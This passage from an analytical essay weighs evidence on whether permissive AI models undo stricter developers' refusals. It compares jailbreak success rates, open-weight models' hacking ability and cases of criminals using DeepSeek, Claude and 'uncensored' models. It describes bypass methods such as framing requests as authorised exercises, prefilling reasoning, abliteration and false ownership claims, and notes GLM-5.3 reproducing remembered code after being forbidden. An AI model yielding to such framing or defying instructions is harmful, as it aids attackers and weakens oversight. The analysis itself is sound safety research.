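CAISI reported a very different result in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. R1-0528 is a May 2025 update that CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model. CAISI ran the weights itself, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so the 94% doesn't reflect any screening on DeepSeek's service.

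The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the evaluation showed that reliance on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Despite this political message, CAISI's numbers are close to what DeepSeek had found for the original R1's bare weights. CAISI also found that AI agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as agents running on American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. Such hijacking endangers the agent's own user, but its rate doesn't measure how readily the model helps a user with harmful aims.

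The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) also covers R1-0528 and gives it a score of 39.6% under jailbreak, less than half of CAISI's figure for the same model in the same month. One reason is that "under jailbreak" can refer to different kinds of attack. Some jailbreaks work much better than others, and a model may have learned to resist one kind but not another.

The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Suppose a jailbreak works on a model 40% of the time and repeated attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.4)^5, or about 92%. A tester who sends each request once would report 40%, while a tester who tries five times would report 92% for the same model. Real attempts are not independent, so the true increase is probably smaller. Still, Cisco's program searched for a jailbreak for each request, which will produce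 higher rates than a single standard prompt.

| Test | What the testers ran | Requests | Result for R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | R1 | 50 from HarmBench, with an automated search for jailbreaks | 100% attack success |
| Arrieta and colleagues | 70-billion-parameter version, downloaded | 1,260, no automated jailbreaking | 12% unsafe |
| Zhang and colleagues | Full R1 | Risky questions in Chinese | 68% refused, 0% harmful |
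| DeepSeek | Full R1, weights alone | 1,120, plain and then jailbroken | 25% unsafe, then 86% |
| DeepSeek | Full R1 with risk control | The same | 8.5% unsafe, then 4.3% |
| CAISI, in NIST's summary | R1-0528, weights alone | Overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak | 94% answered |
| *FlagEval Findings Report* | R1-0528 | 120 plain, 96 jailbroken | Scores of 30%, then 40% |

Measured safety can depend as much on the choice of requests as on the choice of jailbreak. DeepSeek also ran HarmBench without jailbreaks, and R1's weights scored 35 out of 100 for safety, against 84 for o1. That implies unsafe responses to about two-thirds of plain requests, far more than the 25% on DeepSeek's own questions. DeepSeek attributes this to HarmBench's copyright cases, since R1 would print the lyrics of a famous song when asked. R1's score rose to 58 when the graders did not see its chain of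 reasoning, so a good part of the unsafe material was only in the reasoning.

### Whether the answers are any use

A model can comply with a harmful request and still give no real help. Its reply might be vague or wrong, or might answer a harmless version of the request without saying so. A test that counts such replies as successes makes harmful help look easier to get than it is.

The *FlagEval Findings Report* allows for this with a scoring method called StrongREJECT. A refusal scores zero, and any other answer scores higher the more specific and convincing it is. This may partly explain why R1-0528 did so much better there than in CAISI's test.

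Counting only useful answers can greatly change how two models compare. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports two success rates for an automated attack on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. By the ordinary measure, the attack succeeded 60.9% of the time against GPT-4o and 40.0% against Claude. When the researchers counted only answers with actionable harmful content, the rates fell to 45.8% for GPT-4o and zero for Claude. Claude's apparent failures were educational answers with caveats, harmless readings of the request, or replies that pointed out the jailbreak. A government buyer who went by the ordinary rate would conclude that Claude was "broken 40% of the time".

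Jailbreaking does not seem to make DeepSeek's models much less capable. FAR.AI found that a jailbroken V4-Pro kept nearly all its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding. That finding is a stronger reason for concern than the 98% to 100% success rates, since some jailbreaks might have left the model answering everything badly.

Even a usefulness score measures only how specific and convincing the grader finds an answer. Nobody tries the instructions out, so a wrong recipe can still score well. Only tests of the model's ability at the task itself can show whether its help would work.

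### Grok, Mistral, Meta and the other developers

The *FlagEval Findings Report* is especially useful for comparing developers because it tests many companies' models with the same prompts and scoring. The table shows some of its results. Higher scores mean more harmful help.

| Model | Developer | Release | Plain requests | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | xAI (US) | Hosted | 50.0% | 76.0% |
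| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | Alibaba (China) | Open-weight | 30.0% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | DeepSeek (China) | Open-weight | 30.0% | 39.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google (US) | Hosted | 26.7% | 30.2% |
| Magistral Medium | Mistral (France) | Hosted | 21.7% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-235B, July 2025 version, with reasoning | Alibaba (China) | Open-weight | 9.2% | 17.7% |
| Grok 4 | xAI (US) | Hosted | 18.3% | 5.2% |
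| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic (US) | Hosted | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | OpenAI (US) | Hosted | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | OpenAI (US) | Open-weight | 1.7% | 0.0% |

Neither nationality nor open weights explains the order of the models' scores. The most permissive model here is American and hosted, while the one with the lowest scores, gpt-oss, is also American but has open weights. OpenAI trained strong refusals into gpt-oss, although people who download it can remove them.

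Some of the largest differences are between models from the same company. Grok 4 scored 5.2% under jailbreak, while Grok 3 mini scored 76%, and Alibaba's July update lowered Qwen3's score from 63.5% to 17.7%. A developer can evidently become much less permissive within months, but the earlier Qwen3 weights are still in circulation.

Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 both scored lower under jailbreak than on plain requests. The two sets contained different requests, so the columns are not a strict before-and-after comparison. These models may also have learned to treat the form of a jailbreak as a warning sign, which would have made them more likely to refuse.

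Cisco tested models again in 2026 with much larger samples. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared 15 hosted American models on 2,006 single prompts each. It also reports 6,986 attacks made during longer conversations, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 2.2% of the single prompts and 11.2% of the attacks in conversation succeeded. The corresponding rates were 2.7% and 24.7% for GPT-5.4, and 18.1% and 73.4% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off had the highest rate in conversation, at 88.3%. With reasoning on, its rate was about 45 points lower.

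Some models did worse in conversation, but Amazon's Nova Lite improved by about 35 points, and the related Nova 2 Lite had the lowest conversation rate of all, at 7.9%. A ranking based on single prompts would therefore have put some of these models in the wrong order.

The nearest comparison for Mistral is Cisco's earlier study of eight open-weight models, in which Mistral Large-2 had the highest rate in conversation, at 92.8% (SiliconANGLE, 2026). That is only a few points above Grok 4.1 Fast, the most permissive hosted American model on this measure. Cisco says that in both studies, the models that got much worse in conversation tended to come from companies whose public statements emphasise capability over safety.

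Meta's permissiveness is harder to judge. Its 96% in the first Cisco test came from a 2024 Llama model and can't be used to predict how Muse Spark Open would do.

The rates from these studies cannot be put on one scale, but the studies agree more closely on which developers' models are strictest. Recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored low with FlagEval's prompts and on Cisco's single prompts, and they were the most resistant when FAR.AI tested American flagships in 2026. The models at the permissive end have changed over time and have included R1, Llama 3.1, Mistral Large-2 and several versions of Grok. Premise 1 is thus well supported, but the most permissive developer has not always been the same company or from the same country. Tests of newer Chinese models such as GLM and Kimi have not changed that.

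### What the percentages are percentages of

A refusal rate is an average over whatever requests the testers included, but the argument applies to one task at a time. Scores on FlagEval's plain requests, where higher means more permissive, varied widely by category. R1-0528 scored 75% on cybercrime and 0% on harassment. Grok 4 scored 0% on cybercrime, 25% on harassment and 55% on a category called general harm. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the strictest models overall, scored 30% on cybercrime, where GPT-5 scored 5% or less. The most permissive model for a person who wants help with an intrusion is therefore different from the most permissive model for a person who wants to abuse somebody online.

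These breakdowns use only 20 requests per category, so a single answer moves a category's score by five percentage points. Even with larger samples, the score can mislead if most of the requests are minor. In the 2026 Cisco study, failures on single prompts were concentrated in hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. A company can reasonably decide to let its model swear, which raises the model's failure rate without making anyone more dangerous.

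Many requests in these tests also have answers that anyone can find. Gizmodo reported that Adversa AI, another security firm, got R1 to explain how to make a bomb and how to hotwire a car. The hotwiring instructions add very little to what a person could learn from a video. Each answer counts as one failure in an attack success rate, although the two add quite different amounts of risk.

Graders are usually language models, which make errors of their own. Arrieta and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and then checked by hand every answer it had marked as unsafe or uncertain. It had marked 161 of R1's answers as unsafe, and the researchers confirmed 148. For o3-mini they confirmed only 13 of 20. Without the manual check, the relative gap between the two models would have looked smaller. The researchers did not recheck the far more numerous answers that GPT-3.5 had marked as safe, so both models may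 have done worse than reported. The manual check also depended on judgement, and the researchers, who are based in Spain, noted that people elsewhere might disagree with them about an answer on civilian use of firearms.

DeepSeek had a similar problem with HarmBench. It found that the usual grader, a small model, was unreliable and replaced it with GPT-4o, so its scores are not comparable with those of groups that kept the original grader.

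Developers can also train on public prompts. A model may learn to refuse the requests in a well-known benchmark without becoming better at refusing new ones, which is why Arrieta and colleagues generated new requests from recent news. Training on the prompts makes a model look stricter than it is, so it could not have produced R1's 100%, but it is a reason to be cautious about the very low rates that the strictest models now get on well-known tests.

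## Whether a permissive model is as capable as the restricted ones

Premise 2 of the argument is that the permissive developer's model can do the harmful task, which refusal tests don't establish. The best evidence on this comes from the open-weight models of 2026, because public institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan have measured how well these models attack computer systems.

A model is comparable if it can do the particular task, whatever its general ranking. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8 (90.9%) and a little below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (95.5%). But on ExploitBench, which tests turning software flaws into working attacks on a browser, it was well behind, scoring 21.4% against 38.1% for Opus 4.8 and 40.7% for GPT-5.5.

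A permissive model can be useful to criminals even if it is less capable than the restricted ones. CAISI tested the American models without system-level safeguards, in versions that ordinary customers cannot use. If those safeguards stop a criminal from using Opus 4.8 in an attack, the criminal may do better with GLM-5.2, despite its lower score. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that models at GLM-5.2's level could already transform much of cybercrime by letting criminals manage teams of semi-autonomous agents through the stages of an intrusion. If Saxe is right, models much less capable than the best available are enough for many harmful tasks.

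### How testers measure hacking ability

An exploit is a program that uses a flaw in software to make someone else's computer do what the attacker wants. ExploitBench, a test developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, covers 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, an AI model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. The test software runs the exploit and checks for 16 capabilities, from the easiest, crashing the program, to the hardest, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target.

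Building an exploit is only part of an intrusion. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a test called "The Last Ones", which simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It has to plan and recover from mistakes as well as write code.

Both tests are easier than a real attack in some respects. ExploitBench uses V8 without Chrome's other protections, and nobody defends the simulated network or responds to alarms. But the testers run the model's code to see whether it works, so a confident wrong answer scores nothing. These results are therefore much better evidence for premise 2 than the graders' scores in most refusal tests.

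### GLM-5.2 and requests that look legitimate

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, with hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on CAISI's unpublished software-engineering test. Z.ai could not have trained the model on that test, so CAISI's lower estimate is probably more accurate.

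CAISI also tested whether GLM-5.2 would refuse to help with cyberattacks. It refused most of 30 requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks also often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks and kept working on them for as long as the test allowed, up to 300 turns.

This is probably because of how CAISI posed the tasks. Each of the 30 requests clearly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. An ExploitBench task asks for an exploit without naming a victim, as a security engineer might, so a model that has learned to refuse based on stated intentions has little reason to refuse.

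An attacker doesn't need to state their intention, so GLM-5.2's refusals are a low barrier for anyone who knows how to set up the task. They may still stop a novice who asks outright for help breaking into somebody's account. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the institute's work testing GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as "largely unimpeded by safeguards". V4-Pro occasionally refused, mainly when asked to reverse-engineer a program, but the testers got past this by asking again.

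Price was no obstacle either. At the developers' advertised rates, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro was much less capable on that test.

### Kimi K3 and the difference between an average and a success

Moonshot released Kimi K3 a month after GLM-5.2. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together and found it more capable than GLM-5.2 but much less capable than the leading American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. On ExploitBench, it achieved arbitrary code execution in none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

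Kimi K3 still scored 32% on ExploitBench because the test gives credit for partial progress. Such a score can overstate or understate how useful a model is to a misuser. A model that always stops halfway is useless to a misuser who needs a complete exploit, so for that task Kimi K3 was not comparable and premise 2 failed.

The average on the simulated network understates the risk from Kimi K3, because a misuser can run a model many times and needs only one success. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, while the two best models did so in six and seven out of ten. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, seven attempts would be more likely than not to include at least one.

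One success in ten attempts is weak evidence for that 10% rate, since the true rate could plausibly be below 1% or above 40%. Failed attempts also have no consequences in the simulation, but on a real network they might alert the defenders. The two institutes conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if somebody directs it to and gives it initial access.

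### GLM-5.3 and the model that Anthropic withheld

The strongest evidence for premise 2 comes from GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August 2026 and published about two weeks later, after a delay for safety work. Z.ai built it from the same base model as GLM-5.2 but trained it longer and on more varied tasks. The training included practice at finding software flaws in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

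The natural comparison is with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April but withheld from commercial release (Chmura 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Anthropic's researchers were concerned that the model could not only find flaws but also turn them into the building blocks of an exploit and combine these into a complete attack (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*).

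Less than five months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a model with results similar to Mythos Preview's on one important test. Anthropic gave each model 410 attempts at ExploitBench tasks. According to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference small enough to be chance. On a harder internal test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did.

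Anthropic's researchers then tried GLM-5.3 on software with flaws that nobody had reported. In one session, it found several in a browser's JavaScript engine, the component that runs code from web pages, and combined them into an exploit that would let a malicious page read files on a visitor's computer. This took about a day and less than an hour of a researcher's attention. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into an exploit in eight hours, at a cost of $20.40 and with 20 minutes of a researcher's time.

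The model's safeguards did little to prevent this kind of use. It refused a direct malicious request, but it engaged 64% of the time when the researchers presented the same work as an authorised security exercise. The rate rose to 92% when they wrote the opening of its reasoning and had it continue from there. They also altered the model's weights to weaken its refusals, a technique known as abliteration. The altered version engaged in every case and kept broadly similar scientific ability. Other developers had published their own altered versions within days of the model's release.

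Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards "between 64% and 100% of the time". The 100% figure comes from an altered version of the model, which only someone with the weights can make. This result can fairly be counted in judging how hard GLM-5.3 is to misuse. It does not show how the two companies' refusals compare, because users cannot get Claude's weights to try the same thing. Anthropic reports that the attacks did not succeed against its own safeguarded models.

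### Whether other testers agree

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells restricted access to its strongest hacking models, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger of a free alternative. It also designed and graded its own comparison. But some of the support for the claim about capability comes from Z.ai.

By Z.ai's own account, its GLM-5.3 model could find flaws as well as the newest restricted model, Mythos 5, but was clearly worse at exploiting them. On CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming known flaws, Z.ai reported 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Mythos 5, the more advanced successor to Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, it reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5, according to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. In a timed test of building exploits, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in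 six. Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247, a much larger gain from the extra four hours.

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems. Some of those systems were available only to vetted users, so GLM-5.3 may have been closer to the systems the public could use. CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in warning about Chinese models, but CAISI's measurements agree fairly well with Z.ai's.

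Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, nearly reached the opposite conclusion because of its test settings. It had reported on 2 October that advanced exploit-building was not yet widespread among open-weight models. It then tested GLM-5.3, which scored only 0.61 out of 16 on ExploitBench, less than GLM-5.2. The institute found in the logs that GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything to the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks, according to the news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). After the institute changed three settings that governed how the test software handled the model's reasoning, the score rose to 8.34.

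The corrected score is 52% of the maximum, close to Z.ai's 54%. CAISI got about 61%, but it counted the best of three attempts at each task. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 reached the top tier of exploits in eight tasks, Opus 4.8 in one and GLM-5.2 in none. The Opus 4.8 result came from the earlier round, so the institute may have underestimated that model. A low score can therefore reflect a tester's mistake, and the institute warns that attackers can change the tools and settings until a model works.

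Irregular, an AI security company, tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of 13 scenarios at least once and refused none. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate assessment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios. The scenarios were not identical, but the difference is large enough to suggest that GLM-5.3 was still far behind GPT-6 Astra at sustained intrusions.

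| Task | GLM-5.3 | Restricted or hosted model | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and confirming known flaws | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% | Z.ai |
| Building complete V8 exploits | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 attempts | Anthropic |
| ExploitBench, with credit for partial progress | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% | Z.ai |
| ExploitBench, with credit for partial progress | 52.1% | Opus 4.8: 32.6% | Japan's AI Safety Institute |
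| Attacks in many stages | 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 different scenarios | Irregular |

Irregular also found that some good scores may partly reflect memory of the code. In a separate test, it planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model remembered from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can presumably spot what has changed, which would not help it with a program it has never seen. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when Irregular forbade it. Hosted models have shown the same reliance on memory, so this may inflate all the models' scores without changing their ranking much.

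Memory is less likely to explain results on new software. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports a test by the research organisation Epoch AI that used recent security fixes for the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish a fix in the source code before it reaches users, and anyone can study it in the meantime to learn what was wrong. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attack worked if a user simply visited a web page.

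Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Irregular's findings, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. At the August launch, the company said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks, had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and would limit the most sensitive functions to verified users. It also argued that a few companies should not control advanced defensive tools, because small security teams and open-source developers need them too.

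That defence of openness is reasonable, and Hugging Face's experience in July supports it. The claim about safeguards is weaker, since screening and monitoring protect only Z.ai's own service. Anthropic's phrase "without meaningful safeguards" is about right for the downloaded file but too strong for the hosted service, which Anthropic did not show to be unprotected.

### How long the lag is

GLM-5.3 is evidence that premise 2 holds for building exploits, but only after a delay. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August. In between, the restrictions on Mythos Preview covered an ability that no open-weight model was known to match.

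Several groups have tried to measure this lag. Their estimates run from four to eight months.

| Source of estimate | Open-weight model | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70 short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Several hacking tests combined | About 4 months |
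| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Open models in early 2026 | Length of hacking task | About 5.7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | General ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Leading open models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |

The estimated lag varies partly with the kind of task. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on short tasks, but only a model almost seven months older on simulated networks. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it used few networks. Irregular's results also suggest a longer lag for sustained attacks. The first hosted model it saw begin to complete such scenarios was GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3.

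CAISI's estimate of four months and Epoch AI's of six to seven seem to differ mostly because they use different dates. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160 on Epoch AI's index, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Mythos Preview, also released in April, scored 165. The gap is six to seven months if measured from these March and April releases to October, when Mantell and Stewart wrote, and four to five if measured to GLM-5.3's release in August.

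The time between the two releases measures how long the restriction delayed the capability's spread, which is the lag that matters for the argument. Counting from October instead indicates how far ahead the strict developers are now. By then, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had both reached 171, while GLM-5.3 was still the best open-weight model.

CAISI's estimate also depends on a method borrowed from the design of school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and calculates the probability of success as

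p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

When a model's ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ), the model succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then looks for the date when the leading American models reached the open-weight model's ability. On CAISI's published scale, a 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger should solve it about 91% of the time.

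This allows CAISI to compare models that were not all run on the same tests, but it gives each model only one ability score, θ. GLM-5.3 appears to be level with Mythos 5 at finding flaws but far behind GPT-6 Astra at long intrusions. A single θ would put it somewhere in between and give the wrong lag for both tasks. The estimates can also be based on little evidence. Kimi K3's came from ExploitBench alone, and Mantell and Stewart warn that some of Epoch AI's scores come from only a few tests.

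Lyptus Research, an AI safety research company, measured the length of the tasks that models could complete by the time a human expert would need. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that this length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and that open models trailed by about 5.7 months. Open models could therefore complete tasks roughly half as long as the leading models could. But a larger computing budget more than tripled GPT-5.3 Codex's limit, from 3.1 hours to 10.5, so an attacker willing to spend more may be able to make up part of the lag with an older model.

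Estimates of general ability are a poor substitute for tests of specific harmful tasks. CAISI found DeepSeek-V4-Pro about eight months behind the American frontier overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the leading open-weight models since January. The two organisations used different tests and compared different models, and neither figure is specific to any harmful task.

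Open-weight models' lag in hacking ability has probably shortened. AISI measured it at six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, and at four to seven months for the 2026 models it tested. Before GLM-5.3 was released, AISI cautioned that this trend could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the sudden improvement in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3 came close to matching it at building exploits, within the same four to seven months.

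### What defenders did with the head start

Stricter refusals add some protection while permissive models are less capable than restricted ones. That protection ends when a permissive model catches up, but people may still be safer than they would have been if defenders have used the time well.

Anthropic expected other developers to match Mythos Preview's capability before long, so it gave the model to trusted defenders first, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This is a substantial result, but the number comes from Anthropic and counts flaws found rather than flaws fixed. A flaw remains useful to an attacker until maintainers have fixed it and users have installed the fix.

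The value of a head start therefore depends on how quickly defenders repair flaws. Suppose, for illustration, that they repair 10% of the remaining flaws each month. About 66% would be left after four months and 48% after seven. The longer head start would help, but attackers with a newly capable open-weight model would still find many flaws in either case. Doubling the repair rate to 20% would leave about 41% after four months, so faster repairs could help more than three extra months of restriction.

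Publishing a fix can also help attackers for a short time, as Epoch AI's Firefox test showed. The fix gives clues to the flaw it removes, and GLM-5.3 can use them before most people have the update. Maintainers who relied on attackers needing weeks to work out the flaw from the fix may have to deliver updates much faster.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, questions how much the delay helped. A few weeks earlier, Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April, since GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold with little public sign of disaster. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October made Lambert more nervous about that argument, but not enough to abandon it. The comparison with April is imperfect because defenders had already had Mythos Preview for months when GLM-5.3 arrived.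 The few signs of harm in September could therefore mean that the head start worked.

A column in Lawfare calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments concentrate on tightening cybersecurity instead. The evidence on lags supports the prediction that restricted capabilities will spread, but restriction is not pointless. Tightening cybersecurity takes time, and restricting the most capable models for a few months is one way to gain that time.

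### Whether biology resembles computer security

Most of the 2026 evidence on open-weight models concerns hacking, and AISI warns against using it to infer other capabilities. For biology, there is some evidence that open-weight models are more permissive, but much less evidence about whether they can do the dangerous work.

CAISI asked GLM-5.2 a set of sensitive biology questions. It answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than other Chinese models. Public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test supports premise 1 but does not settle premise 2.

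General science scores suggest that the difference in knowledge is small. Besides its near-equal score on GPQA Diamond, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% on science olympiad problems, compared with 79.5% for Opus 4.8 and 83.0% for Mythos Preview. Both tests mix biology with physics and chemistry. Neither tests whether a model can help a novice work out why a laboratory procedure failed, a skill that may matter more for making a weapon.

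There is reason to expect a longer lag in laboratory skill. A computer can check within seconds whether an exploit works, so a developer can let a model practise on a huge number of attempts, as Z.ai did with software flaws. Laboratory experiments are too slow and expensive to run in the same numbers. Models can learn textbook knowledge without such practice, and open-weight models may have almost caught up there already.

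A lag of a given length would probably also give less protection in biology than in software security. Software maintainers can sometimes repair a flaw within days of learning about it. Vaccines, treatments and systems for detecting outbreaks usually take far longer to develop and distribute, so defenders could do less with a five-month head start. But a biological attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill that a downloaded model can't provide.

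## Whether people with harmful aims switch to a permissive model

A capable permissive model undoes other developers' refusals only if the people those developers refuse then use it. To show this directly, someone has to observe the same person ask one model for help, be refused, and then get that help from another. Reports that hackers use DeepSeek usually show only that they used it, not that another model had refused them first. They may have picked DeepSeek for its price and never tried a stricter model.

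| Case | Models used | Refusals | Move to another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief attacking Telegram apps | A restricted model, then an "uncensored" one | The first model objected to the work | Observed |
| Operator of hijacked televisions | One assistant | It objected after writing the basic tool | None seen |
| Hacker in Zhuhai, China, May 2026 | Mainly DeepSeek; others briefly | OpenAI confirmed refusals | Inferred |
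| Vapor Panda, October 2026 | Mainly DeepSeek; a second, unidentified model | None reported | None seen |
| Four hacking groups, May to August 2026 | Claude and DeepSeek | All four groups got round the safeguards | Several models in use, order unknown |
| Espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025 | Claude | The operators deceived the model | None reported |
| Biological misuse, 2026 | Claude | None described in news reports | None reported |
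| Hugging Face's investigators, July 2026 | Claude Opus and Fable, then GLM-5.2 | Claude refused much of the work | Observed |

### A thief who left after a refusal

The clearest criminal case comes from Talos, Cisco's threat research group, which studied chat logs and files that hackers had accidentally exposed. A Spanish-speaking hacker built an AI agent with the persona of a criminal hacker called Alex to find flaws in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The first model objected. The hacker spent a lot of time trying to persuade it, then moved to an "uncensored" model, which did the work quickly. In at least one case the agent copied an app's database, with details of more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallets, and prepared a withdrawal.

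The refusal delayed this hacker but did not protect the victims. "Uncensored" usually means that somebody removed an open-weight model's refusals after its release. If that happened here, the hacker relied on both the company that published the model and whoever altered it.

Another user in the same logs kept using the model after it began to object. This person was building a tool for denial-of-service attacks, which use many hijacked devices to flood a target with traffic. The model helped at first because the user claimed to be testing a home network. It had already written the basic tool when it started objecting, as the user tried to control what turned out to be nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The user kept arguing that the devices were virtual machines, and the logs show no attempt to find a more permissive model.

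Most of the hackers had little reason to look for a permissive model. Cisco Talos found that a simple claim, such as owning the server or taking part in a hacking competition, was often enough to get help from a strict one. Because refusals did not stop these hackers, the fact that they stayed with a strict model doesn't show what they would have done if the refusals had held.

### Campaigns that ran on DeepSeek

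The best-known DeepSeek case is in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), which the security company CrowdStrike published on 29 October. Vapor Panda is CrowdStrike's name for a Chinese-linked espionage group. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that within 11 days the group attacked more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries and American defence companies, in at least 14 countries. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers got into nine of the organisations. A human operator gave instructions at decision points, while AI agents chose and ran most of the commands.

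The agents ran mostly on DeepSeek, with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. CrowdStrike had never seen Vapor Panda use AI tools before, so the group is not known to have switched from another model, and the published accounts include no refusals. The case shows that a permissive developer's model can be useful to spies, but it is not evidence that stricter developers had refused to help them.

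Price could explain the choice just as well. In one intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, the word fragments by which companies bill AI use, so each extra dollar per million tokens would have added $1,400 to the cost. A Chinese-speaking group may also find a Chinese service easier to reach and pay for.

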